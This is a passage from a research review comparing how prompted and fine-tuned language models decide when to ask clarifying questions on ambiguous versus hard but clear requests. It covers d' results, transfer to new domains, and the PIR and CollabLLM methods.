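The table shows results for conversations without retrieved documents, where the ambiguous questions and the clear but hard ones mostly came from the same process. All the prompted models received detailed instructions on when to ask. The d' values, calculated from the published accuracies, have a sampling error of around 0.3.

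| Model | Asked, ambiguous (%) | Asked, hard clear (%) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-micro, prompted | 31.0 | 36.7 | −0.2 |
| Granite-4.0-micro, fine-tuned | 72.4 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, prompted | 34.5 | 44.3 | −0.3 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 84.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 60.3 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 94.8 | 51.9 | 1.6 |

With a prompt alone, the two small Granite models couldn't tell the ambiguous questions from the hard but clear ones at all. After fine-tuning they could, which suggests they learned a new distinction. GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished them about equally well without fine-tuning, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked far more readily, so it might only need a higher threshold for asking.

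The fine-tuned models may have learned the annotators' conventions as well as how to recognize ambiguity. When two of the researchers relabeled a small sample of 20 hard clear questions, they agreed with each other on 80% of them, whereas the fine-tuned Granite-4.1-3B matched the dataset's labels on 96% of such questions.

He and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned Granite-4.0-micro on two new subjects. Its overall accuracy was 92.6% on banking and 90.2% on telecommunications, compared with 92.4% on the original subjects, so the effect of the training wasn't limited to the topics it covered.

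But the researchers built the new ambiguous questions and the new hard but clear ones the same way as the old ones. In both sets, a phrase such as "this card" might refer to one of several things in the conversation or documents. A model that had newly learned to look for and count those things would do equally well on banking. Success on new topics therefore doesn't show whether training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one, unless the new requests are also ambiguous in a different way.

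The choice of clear questions in training affects what a model learns to recognize. When the researchers removed the hard clear questions from training, Granite-4.0-micro asked for clarification on 97.1% of the ambiguous questions and only 2.5% of the easy clear ones, but also on 64.6% of the hard clear ones. A test without hard clear questions would not have revealed this problem.

Tests on subjects further from the training data are less encouraging or harder to interpret. Li and colleagues gave the model they had trained on financial questions two sets of general trivia questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other, but neither set has ambiguity labels, so we can't tell whether it asked about the ambiguous ones. Some of its questions were sensible. For example, when a user asked who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", it asked which year.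 It may have recognized the ambiguity, or it may have learned to ask for the year from financial tables, where that is often the right question.

Chen and colleagues tested a version of PIR trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy on a set of math problems with a missing condition, a task only modestly different from its training, rose from 7.7% to 25.0%. Its accuracy on TriviaQA also rose, from 19.8% to 25.6%, and to 45.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. But most trivia questions are clear, and GPT-4o-mini alone answered 81.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so the simulated user may just have supplied facts that the model didn't know.

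Abg-CoQA was also a new domain for both PIR and *CollabLLM*, and their d' values there were only 0.53 and 0.66, respectively. The models' tendency to ask carried over to the new questions much better than their ability to tell which were ambiguous.
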